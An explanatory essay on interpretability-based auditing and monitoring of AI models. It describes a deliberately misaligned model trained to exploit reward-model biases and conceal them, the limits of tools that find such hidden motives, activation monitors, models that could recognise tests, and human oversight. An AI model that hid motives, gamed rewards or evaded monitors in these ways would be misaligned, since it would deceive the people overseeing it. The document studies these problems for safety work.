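The auditors of Opus 4.6 couldn't know what there was to find. To measure how often NLAs help when there is a known problem to find, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. The researchers had trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The fictional study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly shared. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this.

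The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, it had to discover the motive behind the odd behaviour. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, while agents with other tools succeeded less than 3%.

Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The one in this test was trained on general text. Agents used it to find features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but found none for exploiting reward models, so even perfect descriptions of the features they found would not have revealed the motive. The NLA was also trained on general text, but it started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it may have kept some knowledge of the invented study. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they often found the study almost immediately, and an NLA gave them no added advantage.

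A success in this test is strong evidence of a hidden motive, but a failure is very weak evidence that there isn't one. Suppose that there is initially an even chance that a model has such a motive, and that an audit detects it 15% of the time if it exists and never raises a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance that the motive exists is still

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.85}{0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.46$$

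Ten independent audits that found nothing would reduce it to about 16%. But repeated audits with the same tool aren't independent, because they share its blind spots. An NLA trained on a later layer of the same model often mentioned specific biases but never the idea of exploiting reward models. The researchers knew which layer to examine because of earlier work, which someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not have.

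Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, describes this asymmetry in general terms. He is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

### Monitors in production

NLAs take too much compute to run on everything a model does. An NLA writes about 500 tokens to explain a single activation vector, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Probes take much less compute, so they are better suited to constant monitoring.

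Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the need for monitors that read activations is growing. Developers have mostly monitored models by reading their outputs and written reasoning, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

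Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that turn internal activity into text, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An unreliable monitor can still be useful alongside other safeguards. If those safeguards miss 10% of dangerous actions and the monitor catches half of those, only 5% get through. A monitor that caught half of all dangerous actions would let 50% through if used alone. The benefit depends on the monitor catching things that the other safeguards miss, and developers know little about this so far. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

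Anthropic's team once mainly sought a full account of how neural networks work. Lindsey now gives priority to research that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In his essay, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. With 2027 less than a month away, Lindsey's assessment implies that a company can use these tools to catch some problems but can't yet conclude that a model is safe when they find none.

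### Whether checking AI requires people who understand it

Researchers disagree about how much the person judging the results of an audit or monitor needs to know about the inside of a model. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes a system for people who know nothing about it. A family doctor who doubts a model's diagnosis could ask the system for the reason. It might reply that the model linked the patient's tiredness to iron deficiency, which is common at that age. If the doctor knew that this assumption didn't fit the patient, an AI agent would find the parts of the network responsible, choose a way to edit them, make the change permanent and test for side effects.

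Barez judges an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice mistakes. This is a better standard for safety than a simulation score, because an explanation can support accurate predictions without helping anyone notice what is wrong. The proposal is a research agenda, though, and nobody has yet shown that the whole system works.

In one of Barez's own examples, a patient has a cough and feels breathless after a long flight, and the model diagnoses a lung infection. The system explains that the model gave too little weight to the flight and to jet lag, and the doctor can have the model permanently corrected. But breathlessness after a long flight can also be a sign of a blood clot in the lung, which can be fatal. An explanation in terms of infection and jet lag omits this possibility, so the doctor would have to think of it independently. If the doctor didn't, the correction could make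 the model worse for later patients.

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, give a reason to want more human understanding than Barez's system requires. An AI that is more accurate than people might still become unreliable in a new field or pursue aims that people don't share. To detect this, people need a check that doesn't rely entirely on the systems being checked. Until there is an independent way to confirm that those systems are reliable, Heidari and Mohseni argue, the check needs people who understand well enough to explain a claim, challenge it and, if necessary, reject it. These people must also keep the skills to carry on without any particular AI system.

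The two positions are closer than they first appear. Barez's doctor understands medicine independently of the model. Heidari and Mohseni don't require every user to understand everything, as long as the understanding exists somewhere in a human community whose members can question one another. They would object to a system in which an AI agent explains the model, chooses the correction and confirms that it worked, and nobody can check the agent.

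*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a possible compromise. An AI assistant would take a question, such as when a model deliberately underperforms, turn it into a testable criterion, and produce data that meet it. People could inspect the data without understanding how the assistant found them. This works well when the assistant finds examples, but less well when it reports that there are none, because people then have to trust that its search was thorough.

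Heidari and Mohseni also accept the use of some things that nobody yet understands. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without knowing how it worked, because they had good evidence that it worked. The comparison supports using a well-tested monitor that nobody can fully explain, provided its makers are open about this. It gives much less support to declaring a model safe based on tests, because a model, unlike a drug, may be able to recognise a test and behave differently in it.

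Barez's proposal therefore best supports investigation, and monitoring where an expert reviews each important decision, because the expert can catch an error in a particular case without knowing how the network produced it. Heidari and Mohseni's argument applies most strongly to declarations of safety. Before a company accepts that the "keeping secrets" feature would reveal any concealment, it needs people who can explain how the model might hide something without activating that feature. They also need to be able to test for this without relying on the model's own account or on an assistant that may share the model's blind spots.
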